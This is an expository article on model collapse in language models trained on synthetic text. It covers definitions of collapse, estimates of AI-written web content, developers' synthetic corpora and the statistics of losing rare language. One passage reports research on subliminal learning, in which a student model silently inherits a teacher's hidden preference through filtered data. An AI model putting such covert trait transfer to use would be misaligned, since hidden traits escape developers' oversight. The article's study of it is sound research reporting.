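# Model collapse and the tracing of linguistic origins in language models trained on synthetic text

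## What are synthetic corpora, and what does model collapse mean?

Synthetic text is text that a language model wrote or substantially rewrote, and a synthetic corpus is a training collection made up largely or wholly of it. Developers produce some of this text on purpose, and they also collect it from web pages that contain chatbot output. Model collapse is a gradual loss of variety and accuracy in generative models, the programs that produce text or images, when each new model learns from the output of earlier ones. Rare material disappears first, which in language means unusual words, uncommon constructions, minority styles and little-known facts. Together these form the tail of the distribution of text. Researchers began to publish on model collapse in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, when chatbot output was spreading across the web.

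The two concerns about synthetic text are that it may damage models trained on it and that it may obscure where their traits came from. A turn of phrase or a preference in a new model may have passed through several older models, and there may be no record of which ones.

### How a language model learns

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the input and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the model next gives "the" a probability of 0.77. Repeating these steps enough times produces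 a text as long as an essay.

Most programs alter the distribution before sampling from it. A temperature setting below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold p. With p at 0.9, the program in the example above would choose among "all", "the" and "your", and would never write "that". *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) lists both settings among the reasons synthetic text has thinner tails than the text its model learned from.

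The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, using the tokens before it. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside its network, to make the correct token slightly more probable. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Researchers often report how badly a model predicts unseen text as its perplexity, where lower is better. Prediction error usually falls along a regular curve, called a scaling law, as developers add parameters, text and computing power.

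A pretrained model can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised collection. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages that commonly follow pretraining. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, a person or another model chooses one of two responses to the same request, and training makes the chosen response more probable. Reinforcement learning for reasoning then rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check. Model-written text can enter the training data during pretraining or at any of these later stages.

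### Four kinds of synthetic text

The simplest kind of synthetic corpus consists of a model's own continuations of existing passages. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, cut a collection of Wikipedia text into blocks of 64 tokens and had a model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced a new collection of the same size. Continuations are convenient for studying collapse because a model without any error would have reproduced the original text exactly, so every difference between the two collections came from the model.

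Rephrasing uses a model to rewrite pages that people wrote. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, had a model rewrite web pages either in the style of Wikipedia or as a question-and-answer conversation. Rephrasing is supposed to change the wording but keep the meaning, so the facts come from a human source while the wording comes largely from the model. It can also remove errors left by web scraping, such as the stray chemical name in a scientific sentence that *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) gives as an example. Rephrased corpora can be very large, and FinePhrase, from *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), contains 486 billion tokens.

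Textbook-style text has no source page. Kang and colleagues took keywords from web pages and asked a model to write textbook chapters about them, with definitions, worked examples and sometimes exercises. The chapters averaged about 450 tokens. The keywords supplied only the subject, and everything else, including mistakes, came from the generating model's parameters. Microsoft's 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1.5 was trained mainly on synthetic textbooks and matched the scores of much larger models, though later Phi models again included selected web text.

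In distillation, a teacher model answers questions or solves problems, and a student model trains on the answers. The student learns to imitate the teacher's output, which may include long written reasoning as well as the final answer. A developer who builds a corpus this way controls the questions but has much less control over the answers.

Real corpora mix these methods. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company Pleias and several universities, describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The source passages from those articles total about 80 million tokens, so the synthetic corpus is roughly a thousand times as large as its human-written source. One model, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3, wrote questions about each passage. A second model, trained on examples from a much stronger model, wrote reasoning and answers. The result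 is partly rephrasing, since every answer in the main part of the corpus is based on a Wikipedia passage, and partly distillation, since the style of reasoning comes from the stronger model.

The type of synthetic text in a corpus matters. Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand models and found that rephrased text caused no degradation at the scales they studied, whereas mixtures with textbook-style text showed patterns that theories of collapse predict. A warning about "synthetic data" that omits how the data was made is therefore hard to evaluate.

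### Eight definitions of collapse

Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as "a degenerative process affecting generations of learned generative models", in which the output of one generation pollutes the training set of the next. A generation is one round of training a model and using it to generate text for training the next model. They distinguish two phases. In early collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that barely resembles the original, often with much less variance.

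This definition requires a loop. Yarin Gal, a co-author of the paper, told Communications of the ACM that collapse requires several steps, each of which depends on the output of the one before. By that criterion, a developer who adds synthetic text once, for a single model, does not risk collapse, though other things may go wrong. Kang and colleagues tested only one round, so their textbook result is at most a sign of what a loop might do.

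In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions of the term, sometimes more than one in a single paper. Several define collapse by a model's average error on real data, which may have to rise catastrophically, rise at all, or keep growing without limit from one generation to the next. Others concern changes in the model's output, such as the loss of variance, the loss of rare data, or the appearance of material unlike anything in the original data. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob and colleagues gave another definition, a change in the scaling law that makes additional text improve the model less than it would have without the synthetic share.

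Much also depends on what happens to the older data. In a loop with replacement, each generation's synthetic text replaces all earlier data, so no human text remains after the first round. In a loop with accumulation, the synthetic text is added to the human text and all earlier synthetic text. If every round adds as much synthetic text as there was human text at the start, the human share falls to a half, then a third, and after *t* rounds to 1/(*t* + 1). The share approaches zero, but the human text stays in the collection. Schaeffer and colleagues consider accumulation more realistic, because existing text stays on the internet after a model is trained. They also describe a variant in which the pool keeps growing but each new model trains on only a sample of it.

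A simple statistical case shows how far the definitions diverge. A researcher fits a linear equation to noisy measurements, uses the fitted equation to generate new measurements with fresh noise, and fits again. Under replacement, the error grows without limit. Under accumulation it rises and then levels off, at no more than π²/6, or about 1.64, times the error of the first fit. Anyone who counts every increase as collapse will say that the accumulating loop has collapsed. Anyone who requires unlimited growth will say that it has not, and both will be right about the mathematics. Schaeffer and colleagues go through all eight definitions for this case:

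| Collapse means that ... | Replacement | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| error on real data rises catastrophically | yes | no |
| error on real data rises at all | yes | yes |
| error on real data grows without limit | yes | no |
| variance shrinks toward zero | no | no |
| the scaling law changes | yes | yes |
| whole clusters of real data vanish or blur together | no | no |
| rare real data vanish | no | no |
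| models produce data foreign to the original | no | no |

Researchers have had the same disagreement about published experiments. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a face-generating model in a loop where synthetic images accumulated. Its error had doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. They called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. A similar objection could be made to the language-model experiment of Shumailov and colleagues, where the error also reached a plateau, although later generations did generate text that the first model would never have produced.

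*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still lacks a general definition, and *Context Collapse* (2026) reproduces definitions from Schaeffer's list without choosing one. However, the camps agree more than their vocabulary suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues reject the forecast that future models will become useless, but they expect some rare data to be lost and say only that the amount and speed are unclear. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, are far more alarmed, particularly about the effect on speakers of languages with little text online. But they too describe a danger that models become narrow, not necessarily that they produce gibberish. The useful definition for questions about language is therefore the one Shumailov and colleagues put first, a progressive loss of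 the original distribution that begins with its tails. Average error can hide this loss because rare words and constructions contribute little to an average.

Mode collapse, which is distinct from model collapse despite the similar name, occurs when a model produces a few common types of output at the expense of the rest. A mode is a peak in a distribution, which here means a common type of output. The term comes from work on image generators, some of which produced nearly identical pictures after a single training run on real photographs. Language models can develop the same fault during fine-tuning, when preference training makes one style of answer crowd out the others. Repeated training on model output is one of several causes, but mode collapse can occur without any synthetic text, so a chatbot's monotonous prose does not by itself prove that it learned from other chatbots.

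### Three senses of origin

Monotonous prose also leads readers to ask where a model got the expressions it overuses, but this question is ambiguous. Suppose a novelist coins the phrase "a cathedral of small decisions" and a few dozen web pages quote it. A teacher model learns the phrase in pretraining and repeats it in thousands of answers, which a developer uses to train a student model. During the student's preference training, raters tend to choose responses that contain the phrase, and the student soon uses it in every other reply.

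The origin of the phrase may be the novel in which it first occurred, the teacher model that wrote the training text, or the preference alignment stage that made it common. All three answers are true, but they are useful for different purposes. A scholar who wants to credit the author needs the novel. A developer who deletes the novel and its quotations from the student's corpus will not remove the phrase, because the teacher's answers still contain it. Someone who only objects that the phrase comes up too often needs to examine the raters' choices.

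Answering any of these questions requires provenance, a record of who or what produced a text and from what. Good provenance does not prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues knew which model had written each training set in their loop and which collection of human text the series started from, but the models still degraded.

Subliminal learning is the opposite case, in which the origin is obscure but the model works well. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, summarise an experiment in which researchers gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it generate training text unrelated to owls. A student model trained on this text also came to prefer owls, even though the researchers had filtered the text and a reader would find no owls in it. The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models. Xie and Hu stress that a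 trait acquired in this way may be harmless and that the student need not perform any worse.

Both concerns apply on the open web, where pages seldom indicate whether a model wrote them, let alone which one. Shumailov and colleagues thought it unclear how anyone could track model-written content at the scale of the web, and suggested that the companies that build and deploy language models share the information needed to determine where a text came from.

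## How much of the text that models learn from is written by machines?

Several studies have measured how common synthetic text is on the web, and their results range from 10% to 35% depending on which pages they counted. The main evidence about text that developers generate on purpose is what they publish about their own models, and a few developers report trillions of generated tokens.

### Three measurements of the web

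In the largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training text. A non-profit organisation builds the archive by scanning the web about once a month, and the sample came from 71 scans between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran the pages through AI detectors, programs that estimate from patterns in the wording whether a language model wrote or edited a text, and corrected the results for the detectors' errors. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

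The growth was uneven across sites. The researchers divided sites into six groups by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to them. In the most central group, about 900 sites including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the least central group, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages, 27.5% did. The two least central groups hold about 70% of pages and account for 79% of the increase since December 2021. AI text also appeared on 29.5% of .com pages, compared with about 6% of .edu and .gov pages.

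*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation Pew Research Center, uses 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl scans. An AI-text detector flagged 10% of the pages in the July 2026 sample. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, but among those dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the detector flagged 35%.

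In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) looked only at newly published sites. They drew monthly samples from the Internet Archive for August 2022 to May 2025 and retrieved the oldest stored copy of each page. They tested the longest paragraph in each copy if it was in English and had at least 100 words. By mid-2025 their detector classified about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

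| Pages counted | Detector output | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| All languages, August 2026 | corrected | about 24% |
| English only, August 2026 | corrected | about 33% |
| English, July 2026 | raw | 10% |
| English, July 2026, dated after ChatGPT's release | raw | 35% |
| New English sites, mid-2025 | raw | about 35% |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the spread in the estimates arises because some cover all existing pages and others cover only new ones. Each scan of the web collects old pages again along with new ones, and pages that went online in 2015, for example, were not written by chatbots. Pew's two figures are consistent if pages from after ChatGPT's release make up a little over a quarter of its July sample. That calculation assumes that pages with dates are typical of all pages, which the Pew researchers say they are not.

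Visokay and colleagues cite work by the search-marketing firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English articles held roughly steady from early 2025 to early 2026. The total amount of AI text in the archive still grows each month as those articles replace older pages.

Language does not explain why Pew's overall figure is the lowest. Pew counted only English pages, and Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 32.8% of English-only pages, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English. The fair comparison is therefore between Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 33%. Both figures come from the same archive, almost the same month and the same detector, a freely available model called Open Pangram.

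Part of this gap comes from the choice of pages. Visokay and colleagues left out every page with less than 500 characters of main text, about 42% of all captures, and stripped out menus and similar material before running the detector. They estimate that without these steps Open Pangram would flag 13% to 19% of English pages. They say this range brackets Pew's 10%, but 10% is below it, so some of the difference remains unexplained. The two teams may have set different cut-offs for a positive result. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 in one study and about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT in the other.

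### How detector errors change an estimate

A detector makes two kinds of error. It flags some human pages (false positives) and misses some AI pages (false negatives). Let *p* be the true share of AI pages, *s* the fraction of AI pages that the detector catches, and *f* the fraction of human pages that it wrongly flags. The share of pages it flags, *q*, is then

*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

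and solving for the true share gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

On English text, Open Pangram caught 72% of fully AI-generated passages in a standard test collection and wrongly flagged 4.5% of old web pages. If 300 of 1,000 English pages contained AI text, the detector would catch 216 of them and wrongly flag about 32 of the other 700, giving a share of 24.8% instead of 30%. If only 10 did, it would catch about 7 and wrongly flag about 45, giving 5.2% instead of 1%. With these error rates, the uncorrected share is too high when the true share is below about 14% and too low when it is above that, so a graph of uncorrected shares would start too high and rise too slowly as AI text spread.

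The correction is much less reliable for languages other than English. Open Pangram caught only 36% of non-English AI passages in tests, so correcting for the ones it misses means multiplying the flagged share by almost three, which also magnifies any error in the 36% figure. The estimate for pages with no English ranged from 13.3% to 18.4%, depending on the modelling assumptions.

In the full analysis, Visokay and colleagues let the error rates vary with features such as language and text length. They measured false positives on the 30 scans from before 2022, when very few people were publishing text from language models, by treating flags on those pages as mistakes. To test this assumption, they ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same company as Open Pangram, on 20,100 of the old pages. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of them. Pangram 4 flagged none of those and only two others,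 which is good evidence that Open Pangram's flags were errors.

The share of AI text in recent pages is harder to estimate because there is no set of known human pages to compare them with. If a detector flags more pages in 2026 than in 2023, AI text may have spread, or the detector may have begun to mistake more human writing for AI text. Visokay and colleagues assume that the error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Under that assumption, the August 2026 estimate stays between 22.3% and 24.2% across reasonable versions of their model. In a small pilot, they instead let the false-positive rate drift gradually, and the final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%. They could not tell from the data which approach was better, so the uncertainty is considerably wider than the published interval of 22.9% to 24.4%.

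The researchers also ran a second, unrelated detector, Binoculars, on pages containing English, but it was close to uninformative there, flagging only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged. All three web studies rely mainly on detectors from the company Pangram, so their results are less independent than they seem. The rise is much more certain than the exact level, and some evidence for it doesn't depend on a detector, since Bestvater and colleagues found em dashes about twice as often on recent pages as in 2023.

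### Effects on the content of the web

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about how AI text changes the web. For each month they measured a property of the sampled pages, such as the share with a positive tone, and checked whether it rose or fell with that month's AI share.

The data supported two of the six beliefs. In months with more AI text, pages were more similar in meaning (a correlation of 0.47) and more often positive in tone (0.56). But the AI share was rising between 2022 and 2025, so almost anything else that changed steadily over that period could produce such correlations. The direct comparison of AI and human pages is more convincing. Average similarity in meaning was 33% higher among the AI pages, and their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. Subject matter could still explain part of this, for example if companies use chatbots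 mostly for marketing.

The researchers found no significant link between AI text and either factual errors or uniformity of style, although 83% of the American adults they surveyed thought that individual styles were disappearing. They also found no significant change in the number of outgoing links or in how repetitive the text was. These results are weak evidence that nothing changed, because the tests had only 33 monthly data points and the correlation for style was 0.24, in the direction the public expected. The researchers measured style by how many three-character sequences two pages shared, which would barely detect a favourite phrase or a standard way of building a paragraph. For accuracy, they recruited 50 annotators to check claims that a language model had extracted from the pages.

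The increase in similarity is the result most relevant to model collapse, because future models have less to learn from a less varied web. However, average similarity between pages is a poor measure of whether rare expressions survive. They could disappear without changing the average much, or remain on a few pages while the rest of the web became more alike.

### The older layer of machine translation

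Machine-written text was common on parts of the web before ChatGPT, because publishers had long used translation software. *A Shocking Amount of the Web Is Machine Translated* (Thompson et al., 2024) examined sentences that appeared online in several languages. Those that appeared in many languages tended to be poor translations, and the researchers concluded that machines had probably produced them. In low-resource languages, which have relatively little text online, such sentences made up most of the translated material and a large fraction of all web text. Much of this material seemed to come from low-quality English pages that publishers had translated in bulk.

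Current estimates of AI text mostly leave out older machine translation. Visokay and colleagues count text that language models wrote or revised, and they treat pages from before 2022 as almost entirely human, so a page machine-translated in 2018 falls in their human baseline. Newer AI text is also hard to measure in many languages other than English, since the researchers had no test data for the languages of 55.5% of the non-English pages in their sample. A developer who collects old web pages in a low-resource language to avoid chatbot output may still collect a lot of machine-translated text.

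Developers now also translate training text on purpose. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a system that translates selected English documents, mostly from the web, into twelve priority Indian languages. It keeps translations that pass a quality check, and people review only a sample. For one training run of 100 billion tokens, NVIDIA planned to use 10 billion tokens of text in Indian languages. That figure combines synthetic and natural text, so it does not give the synthetic share.

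### Corpora that developers generate

Rephrased web text commonly adds between tens of billions and trillions of tokens to a pretraining set, according to *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026). One of the largest documented cases is Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model from Arcee AI. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for the project: about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web pages, roughly 1 trillion in languages other than English, and 800 billion of computer code. The full training mixture contained 20 trillion tokens, and the model was trained on 17 trillion of them. If all the generated text entered the mixture once, it made up about 40% of it. The report's description of the data doesn't include the actual share or the names of the models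 that did the rephrasing.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), also from NVIDIA, gives more detail about where the training text came from. NVIDIA trained the model on 25 trillion tokens. It had previously rephrased only the web pages in its highest quality category, and for this model it extended the method to the next category down. It took pages from 110 Common Crawl scans from 2013 to 2025 and had Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rewrite them using five rephrasing instructions. This produced 2.1 trillion new tokens.

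A larger Qwen model also wrote 31.7 billion tokens of scientific questions with worked reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, from another Chinese company, answered mathematics and programming problems, and Microsoft's Phi-4 cleaned up web pages that contained code. NVIDIA also had a Qwen model revise the English Wikipedia for clarity and formatting. Models from three other companies had therefore written or revised text in this corpus before Nemotron was trained on it, and those models had been trained on their own corpora.

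Published collections are smaller, though developing them can involve generating much more text than they contain. The team behind FinePhrase generated more than a trillion tokens in the experiments for *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, over twice as many as the collection itself contains. SYNTH is wholly synthetic but only about a third of one percent the size of Nemotron 3 Nano's training text, so a high synthetic share does not imply a large amount of synthetic text.

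SYNTH also illustrates why developers generate training text. *It's All Training* reports that a 600-million-parameter model trained on ordinary web data gave no valid answers until it had further training, and after that still scored at least ten points below the same model trained on SYNTH. SYNTH consists largely of questions and answers, which favours it in the comparison before further training. But the gap that remains afterwards suggests that a small model can learn more from generated text than from web pages for the same training effort.

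### Why a web share is not a training share

Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) write in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that most developers who release a model publish its weights (its trained parameters) and little more than a total token count. For their own model, Soofi S, they list each source with its size, number of repetitions and resulting share of the training mixture. They collected about 23 trillion tokens for the first phase of training, and the model processed about 20 trillion of them. Outsiders need all these numbers to calculate the synthetic share of the training text, because a developer may use only a tenth of a synthetic dataset or repeat it four times.

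Measurements of the web cannot replace this information. The 24% estimate covers pages in one recent scan, whereas developers combine scans from many years, most of them from before ChatGPT. They also discard much of what they collect. NVIDIA used only web pages in the upper quality categories for Nemotron 3 Nano, which could remove AI text or favour it. Some developers may also filter pages with detectors, which have the error rates described above.

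Counting pages instead of words also affects the estimate. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 30.2% of long pages and 15.2% of short ones. If AI wrote a similar portion of the affected pages in both groups, AI text makes up a larger share of all words than of the average page, because long pages contribute more words. But a page counts as containing AI text even when a chatbot only edited what a person had written, so the page count may overstate how much machines wrote.

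Deliberate rephrasing can add more synthetic text than all of these sources. A page that a person wrote in 2013 becomes synthetic text when a developer has a model rewrite it, so a training set can be largely synthetic even if people wrote all the original pages. Recent scans also contain chatbot pages, and some of these probably pass the quality filters and are rephrased too, in which case the next model learns from one model's rewriting of another model's text.

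## Why does repeated training on model output lose rare language?

A model trained on another model's text picks up that model's errors and adds its own. Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three kinds of error. Statisticians have since calculated how fast the damage grows in models simple enough to analyse mathematically.

### Three sources of error

Repeated training on model output loses rare language mainly because of finite sampling. Each training set holds a limited number of examples, so a rare expression may be missing by chance. Only unlimited data would remove this sampling error completely.

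Limited capacity is a separate problem. Some models cannot represent a distribution however much data they see. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The fitted curve has only one peak, often in the gap where there were few data points. The next model receives data with one peak, which it can represent perfectly. Without the other errors, limited capacity would therefore distort the distribution only in the first generation.

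Because optimisation is imperfect, training does not find the best parameters the model could have. The usual method adjusts parameters step by step and favours some solutions over others, and the quantity it optimises may differ slightly from what the developer wants.

These errors interact. A model with more capacity can represent the data better, but it can also learn accidental features of its sample and pass them on. *ForTIFAI* (2025) illustrates the effect of poor fitting with a bell curve repeatedly refitted to its own samples. When the researchers added random noise to the fitted values, the tails vanished quickly. With the standard formulas, the curve drifted less but would still collapse eventually.

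Most theorems cover only sampling error, which is the easiest to calculate. *A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) instead analyzes all three errors over a finite number of generations and finds that a constant proportion of human data greatly reduces the damage.

### A word that occurs once in 10,000

Suppose a model learns how common each word is by counting, and a certain word has a probability of 1 in 10,000. In a training set of 10,000 words, the chance that this word is missing is

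(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If a rare word is missing from a model's training data, the model gives it a probability of zero and never writes it. When model output replaces the original data, the next model trains only on this model's output, so the word cannot return.

A word that survives faces a similar risk in the next generation. The cumulative chance of loss is about 53% after two generations and 84% after ten. A word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is almost certain to survive the first generation, but it still has an 18% chance of disappearing within ten.

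The average frequency of these words does not change, because each model on average writes a word as often as it appeared in the training text. If 84% of the rare words have disappeared after ten generations, the remaining ones must be, on average, about six times as common as they were. Sampling error can therefore remove most rare expressions and make a few much more common, even if the models are not biased toward any of them.

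A neural network, unlike a model that only counts words, gives some probability to words it has never seen in a particular context, so a lost word can reappear. But the training text no longer shows how often people used the word or how they used it.

### How variance shrinks

With numbers in place of words, the same loss appears as a fall in variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In each generation, a program draws *n* numbers from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and fits a new bell curve to them. The usual method, maximum likelihood, chooses the mean and variance that make the observed numbers most probable. It measures distances from the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean does. On average the fitted variance is therefore too small by a factor of 1 − 1/*n*, and after *k* generations the expected variance is

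(1 − 1/*n*)ᵏ

times the original. For *n* = 100 and *k* = 100 this is about 0.37.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the bias, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1 if the sample size stays fixed. With the correction, each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. However, a rise of 20% followed by a fall of 20% leaves 96% of the original, so random ups and downs reduce the variance in a typical run. With *n* = 100, a typical run retains about 36% of the original variance after 100 generations, compared with about 13% without the correction. The average across corrected runs stays at 100% because a few runs have very large variance.

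In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) calculated both effects for a bell curve whose mean is known. The expected squared error of the variance grows without limit, as (1 + 2/*n*)ᵏ − 1 times the square of the true variance. Yet the probability that the variance has fallen below any given positive level approaches 1. The error therefore becomes very large when averaged over many runs, even though the output of a single run usually becomes monotonous. Josef Ott's *Context Collapse* strengthened several earlier results of this kind, for bell curves and for regression, to hold for almost every individual run as well as on average.

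### Replacement, accumulation and fresh human data

The effect of keeping old data is easiest to calculate when a model has only one thing to learn. Here it learns the mean of a bell curve whose variance *s*² stays fixed, so the example measures error in the mean and not the loss of tails. The first model averages *n* numbers from human data, and its expected squared error, called the one-round error here, is *s*²/*n*.

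When each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, each later model averages *n* numbers scattered around the previous model's estimate. Every generation adds an independent error with variance *s*²/*n*, so the total error variance after *k* generations is *k* × *s*²/*n*.

Under accumulation, generation *k* averages *k* equal batches. The older batches average exactly to the previous estimate, and the new batch is scattered around that same estimate. Since the new batch is only 1/*k* of the data, it moves the estimate by 1/*k* of its own error, which adds (*s*²/*n*)/*k*² to the squared error. The total is

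(*s*²/*n*) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/*k*²),

which always stays below (π²/6) × *s*²/*n*, or about 1.64 times the one-round error.

In a third arrangement, each generation trains on *n* numbers, of which a share *a* is fresh human data and the rest comes from the previous model. The previous model's error now has a weight of 1 − *a*, while sampling adds the usual amount:

new error = (1 − *a*)² × old error + *s*²/*n*.

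The error stops growing when the two sides balance, at

(*s*²/*n*) / (1 − (1 − *a*)²).

This is about 5 times the one-round error for *a* = 0.1 and about 50 times for *a* = 0.01. The table gives errors as multiples of the one-round error and includes two loops in which the model-written training set grows.

| Training data in each generation | After 10 | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* numbers from the last model | 10 | 100 | none |
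| last model only, growing as *n*, 2*n*, 3*n* ... | 2.9 | 5.2 | none |
| last model only, doubling each time | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| all earlier data plus *n* new synthetic numbers | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
| *n* numbers, 10% of them fresh human data | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| *n* numbers, 1% of them fresh human data | 9.2 | 44 | 50 |

Bounded error can still be large. With 1% human data, the error after ten generations is almost as high as with none, and it then rises for a long time before it levels off. The loop does not collapse in the mathematical sense, because its error is bounded, but its output has 50 times the squared error of the first model's.

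*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) contains the same factor, (1 − *a*)² per generation, for image generators that learn to turn noise into pictures. In a test on small pictures of clothing, when 10% of the data was fresh, errors from the first generation still mattered in the tenth. At 50%, errors lasted three or four generations, and at 90%, only the latest generation's errors mattered.

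Part of the remaining error comes from discarding old human data. With a 10% share of human data, the loop has used 2.9*n* human numbers after 20 generations, including the *n* that trained the first model. Training on all of these numbers and no synthetic data would give about a third of the one-round error, while the loop gives about five times the one-round error.

### How far the π²/6 result extends

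In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) proved the π²/6 bound for linear regression, which fits a linear equation to noisy measurements. They assumed that the true relationship is linear, the noise has the same strength in every generation, and there are more measurements than unknowns. They also assumed that the input features are uncorrelated and equally variable.

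Each new model in their loop also learns from all the earlier data, weighted equally. They note that a larger training set does not help as much without the older data. If each model learns only from the previous model's output, and the amount of that output grows in proportion to the generation number, the error still rises without limit, though only logarithmically.

Xu and colleagues worked out how fast a purely synthetic training set would have to grow to keep the error bounded. In the example of the mean, a generation with *m* samples adds *s*²/*m* to the error, so the reciprocals of all the sample sizes must have a finite sum. Growth in proportion to the generation number, *t*, is slightly too slow, but growth in proportion to any power of *t* above 1 is enough. For example, a training set that grows with the square of *t* is 10,000 times its original size by generation 100. This result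 covers a broad class of models with a fixed number of parameters, provided that their estimates have little or no bias. Estimates that tend to err in one direction require even faster growth.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the bound to exponential families, a large group of standard statistical models that includes the bell curve and the usual distributions for counts and yes-or-no outcomes. The proof requires estimates that behave almost like averages when samples are large, and inputs that come from a known distribution. It also keeps the number of generations fixed while the batches become very large, so it gives little guidance on long loops with modest batches.

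The bound also applies to the word-counting example. If a word has probability *p*, the expected squared error of its estimated probability after one round is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and accumulation increases this by a factor of at most 1.64. Every word in the original human text also stays in the collection. But for a word that occurs about once in *n* words, the typical error after one round is as large as the word's probability. Accumulation keeps this inaccurate estimate from getting much worse but does not correct it.

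### A model that predicts the next token

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, analysed a loop much closer to language. Their model learns the next-token probabilities for each context separately, by counting. They measure how concentrated these probabilities are, or equivalently, how often two tokens drawn for the same context differ. In the earlier example of "So long and thanks for", two draws differ 67% of the time.

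Suppose the training text contains this context *n* times. Drawing two tokens from the new model is like picking two of those *n* examples, with the same example allowed twice. With probability 1/*n*, both picks land on the same example and the tokens must match. Otherwise, they differ as often as two draws from the old model would. Under replacement, the expected diversity therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/*n* per generation, as the Gaussian variance does. For *n* = 100, it would fall from 0.67 to about 0.24 after 100 generations.

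In the end only one token remains. Seddik and colleagues proved that each token's chance of being the last one equals its original probability, so the loop would end with "all" 44% of the time and with "that" 8% of the time. For *n* = 100, their formulas put the average time until one token remains between about 89 and 6,620 generations. Their simulations suggest that the true average is much closer to the lower end.

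Here *n* is the number of times a context occurs, which may be small even in a very large corpus. A context that occurs five times loses on average a fifth of its remaining diversity per generation, and about 89% of the original after ten generations. Rare constructions are therefore likely to disappear long before common ones. The calculation overstates the risk for real language models, which can apply what they learn in one context to similar ones.

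Seddik and colleagues also studied a loop in which every generation trains on the same *N* human examples plus *n* examples from the latest model. Diversity levels off close to its original value. Even when the synthetic examples far outnumber the human ones, their formula implies a long-run loss of only about 1.5/*N* of the diversity, compared with 1/*N* for a model trained on the human examples alone. In the example of the mean, the error is likewise at most 1.5 × *s*²/*N*.

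Nevertheless, Seddik and colleagues recommend using far less synthetic than human data, with the synthetic amount growing only as the logarithm of the human amount. They base this on an upper bound on how far later models can drift from the first. The bound guarantees that drift is small if the recommendation is followed, but exceeding the recommended amount doesn't necessarily cause a large drift. The factor of 1.5 suggests that the recommendation is much stricter than necessary in this model.

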